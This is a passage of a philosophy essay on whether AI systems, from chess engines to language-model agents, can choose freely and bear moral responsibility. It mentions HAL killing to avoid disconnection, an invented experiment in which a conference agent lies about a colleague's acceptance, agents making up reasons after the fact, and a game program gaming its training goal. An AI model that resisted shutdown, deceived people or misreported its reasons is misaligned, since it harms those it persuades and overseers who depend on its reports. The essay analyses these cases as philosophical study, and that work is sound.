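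A program that plays noughts and crosses by trying out its moves therefore has free will of this simple kind, but one that looks up the same moves in a table does not, because it never works out where any other move would lead. McCarthy concludes that this sort of free will depends on a system's structure and not just on its behaviour. Chess programs have also used tables, such as those Ken Thompson built for endgames with five or fewer pieces on the board. A program that searched until five pieces were left and then switched to such a table would lose this kind of free will at the switch, though its opponent might not notice any change in its play.

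People do something similar. A learner driver thinks about what will happen if she brakes, and a year later she brakes at a red light without thinking about it. McCarthy says that much of the point of practice is to replace comparison with automatic reaction, because comparison is often too slow. But the driver once compared the options herself, whereas for the lookup program only the person who made the table ever did.

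The two are harder to tell apart in animals, whose code nobody can read. McCarthy proposes an experiment in which an ape moves a lever to push a prize off a shelf, to the left or the right. The prize then bounces off six baffles and ends up either with the ape or with a rival. Each baffle can be set in one of two ways, which gives 64 possible settings. An ape that has practised on 32 of them might have memorised those, but if it gets the other 32 right without trial and error, it is probably following the bounces in its head. The same method works on a machine only if nobody has given it all 64 answers beforehand.

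McCarthy is the author most generous to chess programs, but he thinks choosing is only part of what blame requires, and he does not claim that a chess program can be guilty. He says praise and blame need more structure, such as a distinction between good and bad actions or outcomes, and that blaming humans also means allowing for human peculiarities such as schizophrenia. He sees a connection with an old legal test for insanity, which asks whether the accused was unable to understand the nature and consequences of his acts. Someone who can't tell where his actions lead can't compare them either. McCarthy notes that we might praise a robot to get it to do more of the same, and says he does not know whether all praise or blame for robots is artificial.

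### Open at one level, settled at another

List's account of free will has three conditions, and he thinks that together they are necessary and sufficient:

- Intentional agency: the system acts on beliefs and goals, as in the previous test.
- Alternative possibilities: it has different courses of action to choose from.
- Causal control: its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

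He explains the control condition with two counterfactuals. When a committee member raises her arm to vote yes, her intention controls the act if she would not have raised her arm without that intention, and would have raised it with that intention in other similar circumstances. The kick when a doctor taps a person's knee fails this condition because the leg kicks whatever the person intends.

Some philosophers think that acting freely does not require alternative possibilities. Dennett's example is Martin Luther, who refused to take back his criticism of the Church and supposedly said that he could do no other. Dennett thinks Luther still acted freely, because the act was his own. List replies that Luther could have done otherwise, but only by abandoning his values, which he was not prepared to do. List's reading seems better, because there would have been little to admire if Luther had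 been literally unable to recant, as a man with a locked jaw is.

But if alternatives are necessary, determinism looks like a serious problem, because it allows each state of a brain or computer only one next state. List answers that what is possible depends on the level at which we describe the system. As a very simplified example, suppose a diner's brain could be in any of four detailed states, and that her state as an agent is the same in all of them: she is hungry, likes both soup and salad, and is reading the menu. Physics leads her to order the soup from states 1 and 2, and the salad from states 3 and 4. Only one order is possible given her detailed state, but both are possible given only her state as an agent. List argues that the options at the level of agency are the ones relevant to free will, because that is the level at which we explain what people do by their reasons. The same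 holds for a computer, which we can describe as a mass of logic gates or as a system with goals.

One objection is that the diner is in only one of the four states. If it is state 1, she is going to order the soup, and leaving that detail out of the description does not give her another possible future. List would reply that describing her as an agent is more than an imprecise version of the physics, because it best explains her behaviour and economists and historians could not do without it. This is a good reason to treat her options as real when we explain what she does. It is a weaker reason to think she deserves to suffer if she chooses badly, since someone who doubts that will want to know whether she could have chosen well in her exact state.

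### Where List and McCarthy part

List concludes that his account should not give free will to a chess computer. We can describe the computer as a function that maps each board position to the next, without mentioning options or goals. This description explains its play as well as one that refers to choices, and is by some standards simpler, so he thinks calling the computer a choice-maker reads too much into it, as it would with a thermostat. With humans, we have no workable alternative to talking about choices.

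List himself raises a difficulty with this argument in a footnote, which is that someone has to specify the function. That person could list every position with its successor, but for chess the list would be far too long for anyone to write. Or they could say that the function takes each position to the one that follows the highest-scoring move, but then the explanation again includes options and a preference among them. The thermostat's whole rule, by contrast, fits in a sentence without any comparison of options. List also says that if an AI system is so complex that explanations without agency become practically infeasible, we can ascribe free will to it as we do to people. A strong chess engine may already be that complex for anyone who has to play against it.

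McCarthy and List are both compatibilists who look at choice from the outside and think that free will comes in degrees. They disagree about what makes a system a chooser. McCarthy thinks it is enough for the mechanism to compare the consequences of alternatives and act on the result. List requires that describing the system as a chooser explain its behaviour clearly better than a description without choice would.

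In one respect, however, List's standard is looser than McCarthy's. He counts anything from slow deliberation to fast instinct as considering one's options, so a goalkeeper who dives to the left without thinking can still be choosing. On McCarthy's account, someone who reacts directly to a situation is not exercising free will at that moment.

For the chess engine, McCarthy has the better case. List says that an explanation's success is evidence that a system has a capacity, not what having the capacity consists in. Such evidence is valuable when we can't see inside the system. But anyone who reads the engine's code can see that it tries one move after another and keeps the best, so we don't have to infer that it compares moves. List is right that this is a very thin sort of choice, because the engine never considers whether to play chess or whether to let a child win.

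### Agents built on language models

List's reason for excluding the chess computer does not apply to a language model, because nobody can write down a short rule for what the model will do. The philosopher and psychology researcher Frank Martela went further in 2025 and argued that agents built on such models already have functional free will. According to Neuroscience News' *Does AI Have Free Will?*, he considered Voyager, a real agent that plays the building game Minecraft, and Spitenik, an imaginary assassin drone. He holds that the only viable way to explain either one's behavior is to assume that it has goals, faces alternatives and acts on its intentions. He does not claim that they are conscious, or that they have "physical" free will, in which intentions would alter physical chains of cause and effect.

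List broadly agrees with this approach but leaves open whether any current system has free will. He rejects the distinction between functional and physical free will because it makes the functional kind sound second-rate. In his view, free will is not a physical property in humans or anything else.

Martela's evidence is weaker than his conclusion. An invented drone can show what we would say about a machine with certain abilities, but not that any machine has them. Voyager is real, but if we can't explain it without mentioning choice, that may partly reflect how little we understand about how it works internally. List's control condition suggests a more direct test. If the agent organising a conference books the town hall instead of a hotel and writes that the hall is cheaper, we can raise the hall's price above the hotel's and run the agent again. If it now books the hotel, the price comparison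 affected the booking. If it still books the hall and writes that the hall has better light, something else probably caused the booking and the agent produced the reason afterwards.

An agent of this kind usually does nothing until someone gives it a task, and critics have taken this to show that it never really acts on its own. List compares such an agent to a hibernating animal, whose agency is dormant for part of the year. The comparison is fair, because the question is whether the agent chooses a venue once it is looking for one. Who told it to look doesn't matter here, since employees also book venues because someone told them to.

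Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* reports Martela's view that moral responsibility may move from the developer to the AI agent, although he says that free will alone is not enough for moral responsibility. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by two philosophers at Sharif University of Technology, objects that List's framework confuses functional autonomy with free will and helps developers shift blame onto their systems. Developers may well try this, but that would only make "the system chose it" a bad excuse. It would not show that the systems don't choose. When a manager tells a clerk to forge a signature and the clerk does it, the clerk's choice does not make the manager any less guilty.

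### Why randomness doesn't help

Keshet denies that the random draw behind each of a language model's words amounts to choice, though it might seem to give an AI agent the open options that a chess engine lacks. One can agree with him on this without accepting the rest of his case against language models.

Suppose the conference agent has compared the two venues and judged the hall better. When it writes the booking, the software draws "hall" with a probability of 97% and "hotel" with a probability of 3% (the numbers are invented). In about three runs out of a hundred, the agent books the hotel despite its own comparison. Those runs are more like slips of the tongue than free choices, and by List's standard they are lapses of control, because the same goals and beliefs led to a different act. If the operator sets the software always to take the most probable word, the agent still compares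 the venues but no longer makes these slips. So choice doesn't need randomness. Randomness isn't enough for choice either, because a roulette wheel has 37 possible results but doesn't compare them.

McCarthy likewise says that making Result probabilistic would not change the nature of simple free will as he defines it. *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified* gives a definition of agency that requires a non-random process inside the system to produce its will. ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?* reports that Martela also takes control to mean that actions are neither random nor coerced from outside.

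An agent can choose to use randomness. A woman who finds two flats equally good may toss a coin to decide between them. She chooses to toss it and to accept the result, but not how it lands. A guard might do best to vary his patrol at random so that burglars can't learn his route. McCarthy explicitly leaves such cases out of his theory, but they fit it well enough if we treat "patrol at random" as one of the options the guard compares.

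A related proposal, *Free will as structured unpredictability*, defines free will as a capacity for autonomous choice that goes beyond deterministic prediction but is not mere randomness. List's own habits are a counterexample. He dislikes alcohol, so his friends can predict that he won't order it in a restaurant, yet he has a choice of drinks like everyone else. If free will required unpredictability, people would become less free as their friends got to know them better.

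### Do determined choices deserve anything?

Someone can accept all this and still deny that a determined choice, however careful, makes anyone deserve to suffer. Greedy John takes the larger sum because he is greedy, and he did not choose to be greedy. He may once have decided to care more about money, but he made that decision because of how he already was, and if we go back far enough we reach his genes and early childhood. Sceptics about free will, such as Caruso and the philosopher Derk Pereboom, conclude that nobody deserves blame or punishment in the retributive sense. They don't think chance would make John deserve it either, because if a random event in his brain had determined his choice, he would merely have been lucky or unlucky.

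List points out that judges don't require a defendant to have controlled the whole process that formed his character, since nobody would then be legally responsible for anything. So the courts don't use the sceptics' standard, but this doesn't refute the sceptics, because they accept that nobody meets it.

The sceptics' argument doesn't depend on what John is made of. Programmers gave the chess engine its goal, genes and upbringing gave John his, and neither chose the source. If the argument works, it counts equally against both, so a critic of the minimal view can't use it to exclude machines but not humans. It doesn't help a defender of the minimal view much either. The defender could use it to put humans and machines in the same category, but only by giving up moral desert for both.

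Libertarians about free will agree that determined choices can't ground desert, but they think that some human choices are not determined. This could separate people from a chess engine only if human brains contain undetermined events of the right kind, which nobody has shown, and machines can't contain them. Briegel and Müller (2015), in *A Chance for Attributable Agency*, defend libertarian free will with a model from artificial intelligence. They claim that an agent with a sufficiently complex memory can use undetermined events meaningfully, and that this answers the charge that libertarian free will makes no sense. If they are right, a machine could have libertarian free will too. Most present software would not qualify, because its "random" numbers come from a fixed calculation, but engineers could connect it to a physical source of chance. To exclude every possible machine, a libertarian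 would have to claim that free will requires something no one can build, such as a soul.

### Values that someone else installed

In an argument meant to single out machines, the philosophers Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä hold that a robot would not be responsible for its acts even if it had all the capacities of a moral agent, because other people installed its values. The question about Ted and his robot was whether a designed machine has any agency of its own. Here the robot may have plenty of agency, and the problem is where its values came from. Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, similarly argues that designed systems generally lack the autonomy that responsibility requires. He allows that some special kinds of design might avoid the problem, and thinks artificial agents have a better chance of becoming moral agents if they evolve.

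It is hard to say this about robots without also saying it about people. Pereboom's best-known argument against compatibilism illustrates the difficulty with four cases in which a man called Plum kills a woman called White for his own advantage. Each time, Plum thinks it over, wants to kill her, and would have refrained if the reasons against it had been strong enough from his selfish point of view.

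1. Neuroscientists manipulate Plum's brain as he deliberates, so that he reasons selfishly.
2. Neuroscientists programmed him at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly.
3. His family and community trained him to do so when he was too young to resist.
4. He had an ordinary upbringing in a world where earlier events determine everything.

Pereboom thinks Plum is plainly not responsible in case 1, and that no difference between one case and the next affects responsibility. He concludes that Plum is not responsible in case 4 either, and if determinism is true, case 4 describes all of us. A robot with installed values resembles Plum in case 2. Anyone who excuses the robot but blames people with ordinary upbringings has to find a difference between case 2 and case 4 that affects responsibility.

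Buckareff argues in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* that when someone manipulates an agent directly, the manipulation becomes part of the process that produces the act, so the agent is not exercising intentional agency at all. In his view, ordinary deterministic causes don't have this effect. If direct manipulation means control at the time of the act, his argument applies to a drone that an operator steers by remote control but not to one whose developers finished work on it a year ago, so it gives no reason to excuse the second drone.

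The relevant difference between the guard and a child may be how precisely their values were installed. The guard's designer can type in exactly the goal he wants, while parents who try to raise an honest child sometimes raise a liar. People who train a machine don't always get what they want either. The trainers of the program that learned to run to the end of the level wanted it to collect the coin. An AI agent built on a language model also gets its dispositions largely from training, so in this respect it is closer to the child than to the guard.

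An essay published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute argues that humans are not "programmed" as robots are, and uses a twin study to show that human intentions don't come from the environment alone. That is true, but if the rest comes from genes, people don't choose their genes either.

A more promising difference is what people can do with their values once they have them. Suppose Lena's parents brought her up to be honest, and at thirty she hands in a wallet full of cash. We praise her rather than giving all the credit to her parents. If she had grown up in a closed sect that punished every question, and handed in the wallet because she couldn't imagine doing anything else, we would be less sure she deserved praise. Her parents' role is much the same in both cases. The difference is whether she can now examine what they taught her and reject it if it seems wrong.

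Defenders of the design argument can answer that history sometimes matters even when a person's present abilities are intact. If surgeons secretly operated on a kind man overnight and he woke up cruel, we would hesitate to blame him for what he did that morning, even if he could think clearly. But the surgeons overrode values he already had. A newly built robot had no earlier values to override, so in this respect it is more like a child than like the man.

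The design argument therefore seems to reach the right conclusion about the chess engine and the guard for the wrong reason. They are not responsible, partly because they can't assess the goals they were given, whoever gave them. A machine that could assess its goals would be in Lena's position, even though its makers chose its first values. The makers might also have chosen the standards by which it later judged those values, but parents do the same for their children.

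### The six systems

To pass this test, a system must work out where at least two courses of action would lead, compare them, and act on the comparison. The test is close to McCarthy's account, but adds List's control condition to check that the comparison determines the act. Some game programs pass, so the third premise of the minimal view is true of them.

- The lookup program fails. Its output could have been different, but nothing in it compares one square with another.
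- The chess engine passes, though its only choices are between moves. List would fail it.
- The game character passes, because his planner works out what different actions would achieve before he takes one. A guard whose designer had scripted every step would fail. List might well treat the planning guard like the chess computer.
- The AI agent built on a language model passes when changing the facts it compares changes what it does. If it only writes reasons to suit an act that it was going to perform anyway, it fails, however well it writes them.
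- The corporation passes, since the airline's board can compare two routes and fly the one that it expects to pay. List thinks that suitably organised groups meet his conditions too.
- The adult human passes, although many of her acts are habits that involve no comparison at the time. Sceptics deny that her choices make her deserve anything, but they don't deny that she makes them.

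## Can the system recognise moral reasons and answer for its acts?

A two-year-old who pulls the cat's tail can pass both tests so far. She expects the cat to squeal, wants to hear it, and picks the tail over her building blocks for that reason. Her parents will stop her and tell her it was unkind, but they won't hold her responsible as they would an adult. So beliefs, goals and choice don't seem to be enough for responsibility, even in a human, and the chess engine and the guard may lack whatever she still lacks.

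A defender of the minimal view can reply that scolding the girl makes her pull the tail less often, so morality regulates her conduct as it regulates anyone's. Strawson (1962), in *Freedom and Resentment*, discusses philosophers who defend blame and punishment in this way, by pointing to how well these practices regulate behaviour. He thinks this defence leaves out something vital, because people who blame an adult are doing more than trying to change what she does next.

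### Resentment, excuses and exemptions

If someone treads on your hand, it may hurt just as much whether he slipped while trying to help you or did it out of contempt, but you will resent the contempt far more. Strawson calls resentment a reactive attitude, along with gratitude, forgiveness and hurt feelings. These are responses to the goodwill, ill will or indifference that people show in their actions. A bystander may feel indignant on your behalf, and the man himself may feel guilty.

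Pleas such as "he didn't realise" or "he was pushed", which philosophers now call excuses, make it inappropriate to resent a particular act by showing that it expressed no ill will. The person remains someone you could resent for other acts. A plea such as "he's only a child" is an exemption, because it concerns the person and not just the act. If we accept it, we stop expecting goodwill from him in the usual way and take what Strawson calls the objective attitude, seeing him as someone to manage, train, cure or avoid. You can fight or talk to a person you see this way, but you can't quarrel or reason with him.

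Chess players take much the same attitude to an engine. They try to beat it but don't resent it for being ungracious. An AI agent built on a language model is harder to classify, since it answers reproaches in fluent English. Suppose the agent organising the conference sends every guest a list of dietary needs, which reveals that one of them is ill. If the human organiser had marked the list as public, the agent seems to have an ordinary excuse. Someone who says "it's only software" exempts the agent from responsibility altogether, and should be able to say what it lacks.

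Our feelings alone can't settle whether resentment towards a machine is fitting, because people also get angry at printers. Strawson thinks that we could not give up reactive attitudes such as resentment towards one another, even if some theory implied that we should, and that our commitment to these attitudes as a whole is not open to review. This may be a good defence of blaming people, but it doesn't establish whether we should start resenting a new kind of system. To decide that, we need to know which capacities make resentment fitting.

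### Thinking about one's own mind

Dennett thinks a system can answer for its acts only if it has higher-order intentionality, the capacity for beliefs and desires about its own mind. Deep Blue, the chess computer, monitors itself a little, since it doesn't search the same line of play twice. But its designers built this in as a fixed policy, which it can't adjust. It also can't discuss the themes in its own play. As far as Dennett knew, it had no way to notice and criticise the settings that govern how it searches and evaluates positions. A human player who keeps losing may realise that she overrates her attacks and start checking them more critically. Dennett thinks that giving Deep Blue this ability would take far more programming than the original project and turn it into a very different sort of agent.

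HAL, the computer in *2001*, appears able to reflect on his own mental states. When he says that he has never seen anything quite like this before, he is noticing that something is new to him, not just reacting to it in a new way. He also tells the crew that he has the greatest enthusiasm for the mission, and Dennett points out that a being who can mean this can also say it without meaning it. A chess engine that displays a score of +2 can't be insincere, although the score may be wrong.

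The philosopher Harry Frankfurt made desires about desires central to free will in 1971. In the terms that Sider, in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, sets out, a person's will is the desire that succeeds in producing her action, and a second-order volition is her wanting a particular desire to be her will. Three addicts who all take the same drug show the difference this makes:

- The unwilling addict wants the drug and also wants to abstain, and she wants the desire to abstain to win. It loses.
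- The wanton addict may have the same two desires, but doesn't care which of them wins.
- The willing addict wants her desire for the drug to move her. According to *Frankfurt's Theory*, she would do whatever was necessary to get the desire back if it faded.

Frankfurt holds that the wanton addict is not a person in the full sense, because she has no preference about which of her desires moves her to act. The unwilling addict is a person, but her will is not free, because the desire that moves her is not the one she wants to act on. By this standard the chess engine is a wanton, because it plays to win but has no preference about whether that goal should move it.

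If a second-order desire settles what I really want, someone can ask whether I endorse that desire too, and so on without end. Greenspan explains that Frankfurt stops this regress by requiring wholeheartedness, a clear higher-level commitment that leads to action. For machines, a bigger difficulty is that second-order structure is easy to build. A designer could give the guard two goals, "catch the intruder" and "protect the paintings", and a routine that turns down the first whenever it starts to crowd out the second. The guard would then have something with the form of a preference about which goal to act on, but would still not understand the reason not to hit a burglar who has surrendered.

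So an agent who assesses her own conduct also needs moral standards to assess it by. Dennett accepts this and says a moral agent needs at least "a modicum of understanding or empathy about the human condition". He deliberately requires only a little, because many people are bad at imagining themselves in someone else's position and are still responsible for what they do. We don't excuse a male chauvinist, for example, for being unable to see women as people.

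### Would a good reason have stopped it?

The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza look at how an agent's conduct varies with the reasons for and against it. In *Moral Responsibility for Actions* (2012), they say that a person has the control that responsibility requires if her act comes from her own reasons-responsive mechanism. A "mechanism" is the process that leads to the act, such as deliberation or habit. *Reasons Responsiveness and the Challenge of Irrelevance* gives the test in rough form, asking whether the agent would have refrained in a range of possible scenarios where she had a sufficient reason not to act.

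The scenarios show what kind of process produced the act, without having to show that the agent could have done otherwise at the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Fischer among the compatibilists who deny that responsibility has anything to do with the freedom to do otherwise. Fischer writes in *My Way Precis* that our status as responsible agents should not depend on what theoretical physicists conclude.

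A great deal depends on how many scenarios the agent has to get right. Take a shoplifter who pockets a bottle of whisky.

- If he has to refrain whenever there is a sufficient reason, the test is too strict. An ordinary thief knows perfectly well that he shouldn't steal and does it anyway, and he would escape blame.
- If one scenario is enough, the test is too lenient. Imagine that he would put the bottle back if theft carried one year in prison, but not if it carried two years or five. He does respond to a reason, but his responses make no sense, and most people would doubt that he is responsible. *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* reports that Fischer and Ravizza call this the problem of strange patterns.
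- Their solution is to ask more of recognition than of action. The thief must recognise reasons in a regular, understandable pattern, but he need act on a sufficient reason in only some possible scenario.

The philosopher Alfred Mele objected with the case of a man whose fear of open spaces keeps him at home. The man would go outside if the house were on fire, but for nothing less. He recognises reasons as well as anyone and would act on one of them, so under the test he is responsible for missing his daughter's wedding. *Revising Reasons Reactivity* tries to repair the account by distinguishing strongly from weakly sufficient reasons. Some repair is needed, because the fire shows only that the man can leave under extreme pressure, and a wedding puts much less pressure on him, however good a reason it is.

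The chess engine will drop almost any plan that loses the queen, and the guard responds to locked doors, but neither responds to moral reasons, such as the fact that an act would hurt or deceive somebody. Gudmunsen argues that responding to such reasons is a condition of moral agency. He thinks a machine could meet this condition in principle, but that the machine in his example, and many others, would still not be responsible because they depend on moral deference, which means taking someone else's word for what is right. A clerk who returns a lost wallet only because a telephone helpline told him to has done the right thing, but if the owner asks why he did it, he can only mention the helpline.

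Deference can't rule out responsibility altogether, because everyone learns most of their morality from other people, and a newcomer to a country is wise to ask what counts as rude. Deference becomes a problem when the person can't come to understand the reasons and act on them himself. The clerk would be in a better position if he could see that the owner needed the money, and if he would have returned the wallet even when the helpline was closed.

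### Four people who are hard to blame

Children, the insane, the brainwashed and psychopaths all make choices, and each can have a different part of this ability missing.

The girl with the cat doesn't yet recognise the reason against what she is doing. She knows that the cat squeals, but she may not connect the squeal with pain, or see why the cat's pain should count against her fun. Her parents tell her that it was unkind long before she fully understands the word, and this is partly how she learns what it means. Responsibility therefore develops gradually, and a six-year-old can answer for pinching her brother but not yet for keeping a secret.

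Insanity can leave a person's moral principles intact. A man with a severe delusion believes that his neighbour is poisoning the village well, and attacks him to save the children. He acts on the sound principle that poisoning children is wrong, but he lacks contact with the facts. Strawson describes such a person as not really living in the real world. An ordinary mistake is different because evidence can correct it. If the man dropped his accusation after seeing a clean water test, we would say that he had been wrong, and perhaps reckless, but not insane.

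Brainwashing damages a person's ability to revise his beliefs. Dennett asks whether the person can still think for himself after the indoctrination, by which he means being open to rational persuasion, new evidence and further considerations. A cult member may argue skilfully from the leader's teachings and still be unable to take in anything that counts against them. The unwilling addict has almost the opposite problem, because she can see exactly what is wrong with her conduct but can't bring herself to act on that knowledge.

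Psychopathy is the most disputed case. The psychopath of philosophical examples knows the moral rules, can recite the arguments for them, and avoids breaking them when he might get caught. He responds well to reasons of self-interest but not at all to moral reasons, such as the fact that an act would hurt someone. Strawson mentions a "moral idiot" who lacks at least some of the attitudes by which people make demands on others and on themselves, and he counts moral idiocy among the things that can put someone outside ordinary relationships. Courts generally do hold psychopaths responsible, and real people with the diagnosis may have more moral understanding than the philosophers' example. But if someone couldn't see another person's pain as a reason, blaming him would be a little like blaming a colour-blind man for mixing up coloured wires. The male chauvinist is different because he can usually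 see the force of moral reasons in other cases, such as when the victim is his brother.

This example matters for machines because it shows that someone can know what people call wrong without treating that as a reason not to do it. A written ethics exam would not identify the psychopath, and it might reveal little about a language model.

Duress does not remove these abilities. Dennett notes that someone under duress is excused, in whole or in part, precisely because she is rational and faces an overwhelming reason to do harm. He imagines defending HAL in court on such grounds. HAL kills to stop the crew disconnecting him, and perhaps no one had told him that disconnection was reversible. If so, his ignorance might be excusable, and his excuse would be the same sort a human defendant offers. Nobody would offer an excuse for the arm that crushed the repairman, because there was nothing to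 accuse it of.

### Keshet's argument

Keshet argues that language models fall on the same side as the robot arm, however well they talk. His target is any model built on the transformer, the network design behind most language models. In outline:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can bear commitments.
2. Bearing commitments requires intrinsic intentionality and the capacity to own one's acts, which he calls self-attributed action.
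3. This kind of agency is the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Transformer-based systems have neither intrinsic intentionality nor the capacity to own their acts.
5. So they are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

He supports premise 1 by contrasting a deliberate lie, which expresses a commitment, if a bad one, with harm caused during an epileptic seizure, which doesn't. The premise can also allow for carelessness if it requires only that the agent be capable of commitments, and not that every blameworthy act express one. A daughter may rightly resent her father for forgetting to collect her from school, even though he was committed to fetching her and not to leaving her in the rain.

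The part of Premise 2 about owning one's acts is plausible. In Keshet's example, someone who intends to keep a promise can recognise afterwards whether she kept it, and can stand by or repudiate it. If she couldn't tell her own promises from other people's, she couldn't do any of this.

The part about intrinsic intentionality is harder to assess because Keshet's requirement that the commitment be meaningful "for the agent itself" can be read in two ways. It might mean that the agent's own states guide it without anyone interpreting them. Then the conference agent could qualify if, with no human watching, it noticed that it had promised a speaker a train ticket and not bought one. Or it might mean that the promise has to feel like something to the agent, in which case the premise is about consciousness and needs its own argument. Keshet allows that intrinsic intentionality may be physical,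 so he can't exclude machines just because they are physical.

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that commitment is a position in a practice rather than a capacity. If you are committed, others can challenge you and impose sanctions, and you bear the consequences. No experiment on a system in isolation could show that it holds such a position, just as no examination of a woman's brain could show that she is the treasurer. Fenoglio agrees with Keshet that responsibility stays with humans, but if he is right, premise 2 is mistaken in treating commitment as a capacity.

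However, a person's abilities matter as well as her position, because they can show that a practice wrongly excludes her. Slave-owning societies often refused to accept the testimony of enslaved people, who were able to answer for what they said. The refusal was unjust largely because they had that ability. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems the standing they now lack.

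Premise 3 is unnecessary because the conclusion follows from premises 1, 2 and 4. This helps Keshet, because his two descriptions of free will don't obviously fit together. He first describes it as a capacity to determine one's actions in a way that external causes alone don't explain. Later he describes it as the ability to act for reasons and regard the acts as one's own, which he says doesn't depend on indeterminism. Most compatibilists could accept the later description.

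### From predicting words to owning acts

That leaves premise 4, and Keshet defends the half about owning one's acts by describing how the models work:

1. In training, a model receives stretches of human text and learns to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word). The preceding tokens always come from the text itself, not from the model's own attempts.
2. The training goal rewards a match with the statistics of language. It includes nothing about truth or understanding.
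3. In use, the model computes a probability for each possible next token, and a sampling procedure picks one.
4. At no point does the system endorse its output or disown it, so the output isn't its own act in the sense that responsibility requires.

The first three steps don't establish the fourth. A training goal specifies what gets rewarded, but a system may learn to meet it in many ways. One way to predict the next move in a written chess game is to track where the pieces are, even though the goal is only to predict the move. Natural selection, which rewards leaving descendants, produced people who feel guilty about breaking a promise. So the training goal alone can't show that language models lack a conscience, though these examples don't show that they have one.

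Keshet's description of training is also incomplete. He says that training doesn't use sampling, which is true of the stage he describes, but developers now usually add another stage in which the model produces its own answers and they reinforce the ones that score well. So models do learn from the results of their own outputs. This is still far from ownership, since a pigeon also learns from the results of its own pecks, but it removes one of the contrasts on which the argument relies.

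A more basic problem is that Keshet looks for ownership in the production of single tokens. A woman who says "I promise" doesn't endorse each syllable, and nobody would find her commitment by watching one nerve cell fire. Her commitment lies in how she acts over the following days, when she remembers the promise, notices if she is about to break it, and apologises if she does. If the conference agent owns its acts, this will also show over many steps. The agent would have to keep a record of its commitments, distinguish them from those of others, and change its plans to make up for a failure. We would have to examine a particular agent to learn whether it does this, because knowing that software samples its words doesn't settle the question.

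Keshet considers the functionalist objection that a state is a belief or a commitment because of its causal role. He replies that matching a human's inputs and outputs doesn't make a system's states meaningful to it. Functionalists can agree, because they care about what happens between input and output, so they can treat the giant chess table differently from the engine even though both play the same moves.

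He has a better point about models that "reason" before they answer. In one common method, the software generates several answers and keeps the most frequent. If six answers name the town hall and four name the hotel, it reports the town hall. This isn't weighing reasons, because the software counts the answers without judging the arguments for them. Other cases are less clear. When an agent writes out a plan, notes that the hall has no ramp for a guest in a wheelchair, and switches to the hotel, the missing ramp may have made the difference. Changing that fact and running the agent again, as with the hall's price, would show whether it did.

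Keshet's most serious evidence is inconsistency. A model may produce the claim that people ought to keep their promises in one conversation and a justification for breaking them in another, with no capacity to reconcile the two. Human debaters also argue both sides, but they usually know which side they believe, and that belief affects what they do after the debate. A model that starts each conversation afresh can't even detect the contradiction. It is like someone with severe amnesia, who could sincerely promise to call the next day but then be unable to answer for the promise. An agent with a lasting record of its commitments would not have this problem, though it might still ignore the record.

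Premise 4 may be true of many present systems, but the way they generate words doesn't prove it. If Keshet answers that even an agent that kept its promises and made amends for broken ones would only be simulating ownership, then the argument depends entirely on the claim about intrinsic intentionality.

### Judgements that move with the wording

If reasons guide a system's moral judgements, the judgements should change when the morally relevant facts change and stay the same when only the wording changes. Cheung, Maier and Lieder, whose 2025 experiment Keshet cites, gave moral dilemmas to language models and to people. The models leaned more strongly than the people towards doing nothing, and most also leaned towards answering "no". Such a model may answer "no" both when asked whether to report a colleague and when asked whether to keep quiet about him. Humans are also sensitive to how a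 question is framed, so this instability doesn't mean a model has no moral understanding. But if a model's advice reverses when only the phrasing changes, the model is responding to something other than the colleague's conduct.

Answers to dilemmas show at best whether a system recognises reasons. To find out whether it also acts on them, researchers have to watch it work. Suppose the conference agent is trying to persuade a well-known speaker to come, and could help its case by writing that a famous colleague of hers has already accepted. In this example, where all the numbers are invented, the researchers run each version of the task 100 times.

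| Version of the task | Says, when asked, that a false claim would be wrong | Writes that the colleague has accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The colleague has accepted | 97 | 90 |
| The colleague has not accepted | 96 | 8 |
| The colleague has not accepted, and the instructions say "be persuasive" | 95 | 52 |

The first two rows would be good evidence that the agent responds to a moral reason, since it almost stops making the claim when the claim would be a lie. In the last row, the agent still condemns lying almost every time but lies in about half the runs. On Fischer and Ravizza's account, that might be enough for responsibility, because the agent regularly recognises the reason and sometimes acts on it. Many people behave like this under pressure from an employer, and we blame them for it. But these numbers alone aren't enough to blame the agent, since they don't show whether it refrained because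 the speaker would be deceived or because "false claim" resembles something that its training penalised. To find out, researchers would need to test further versions, such as one in which a statement is literally true but misleads her just as badly.

### Can a model say why it acted?

Answering for an act also means being able to say why one did it. A model's fluent explanation is poor evidence of this ability, because the model was trained on millions of human explanations and can produce one for an act it never performed. A useful experiment therefore needs an independent way to find out what happened inside the model.

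Fenoglio reviews several studies of whether models can report on themselves. In the most direct, Lindsey inserted the internal pattern for a known concept into a model's activity, measured whether this affected what the model reported about its own state, and checked the report against the concept. The models showed limited introspective awareness that was highly unreliable and depended on the context. Other researchers trained models to have a particular tendency, such as favouring risky bets, and found that the models could describe it when asked. Models also have some ability to estimate what they know and to predict what they would do in hypothetical situations. They can sometimes recognise text they wrote earlier, but this result changes with the wording of the request.

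Fenoglio thinks that no result of this kind could show that a system is accountable, because a system can report accurately on its own workings without making a commitment that others can challenge. He is right that accuracy isn't enough. A smoke alarm that beeps when its battery is low reports its own state reliably, but we don't expect it to justify what it does.

But the results are still relevant, because a system without some self-knowledge can't explain why it acted. Suppose the organiser asks the conference agent why it sent everyone the list of dietary needs, and it replies that it thought the guests had agreed. If that belief did play a part, the organiser has learned part of why the agent acted, and can point out that one guest never replied. If the agent made the reason up, correcting it may change nothing. People also invent reasons for what they did, and often believe them, so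 perfect accuracy is too strict a standard. A reasonable standard is that the agent's explanation usually depends on the real cause, and that after accepting a criticism the agent acts differently the next time the same reason comes up. Accepting the criticism in words isn't enough, because language models can easily apologise without changing what they do.

### The six systems

To pass this test, a system must recognise moral reasons in an understandable pattern, change what it does because of them at least sometimes, and be able to judge its own acts by them when challenged. Whether it must also feel guilt is a separate question.

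- The lookup program fails. It has no reasons of any kind, let alone moral ones.
- The chess engine fails. It responds to reasons about chess, and as usually built it can't criticise the standards by which it judges a position.
- The game character fails. A designer could forbid the guard to hit burglars who surrender, and he would obey, but he would obey a rule to hit only those who surrender just as readily.
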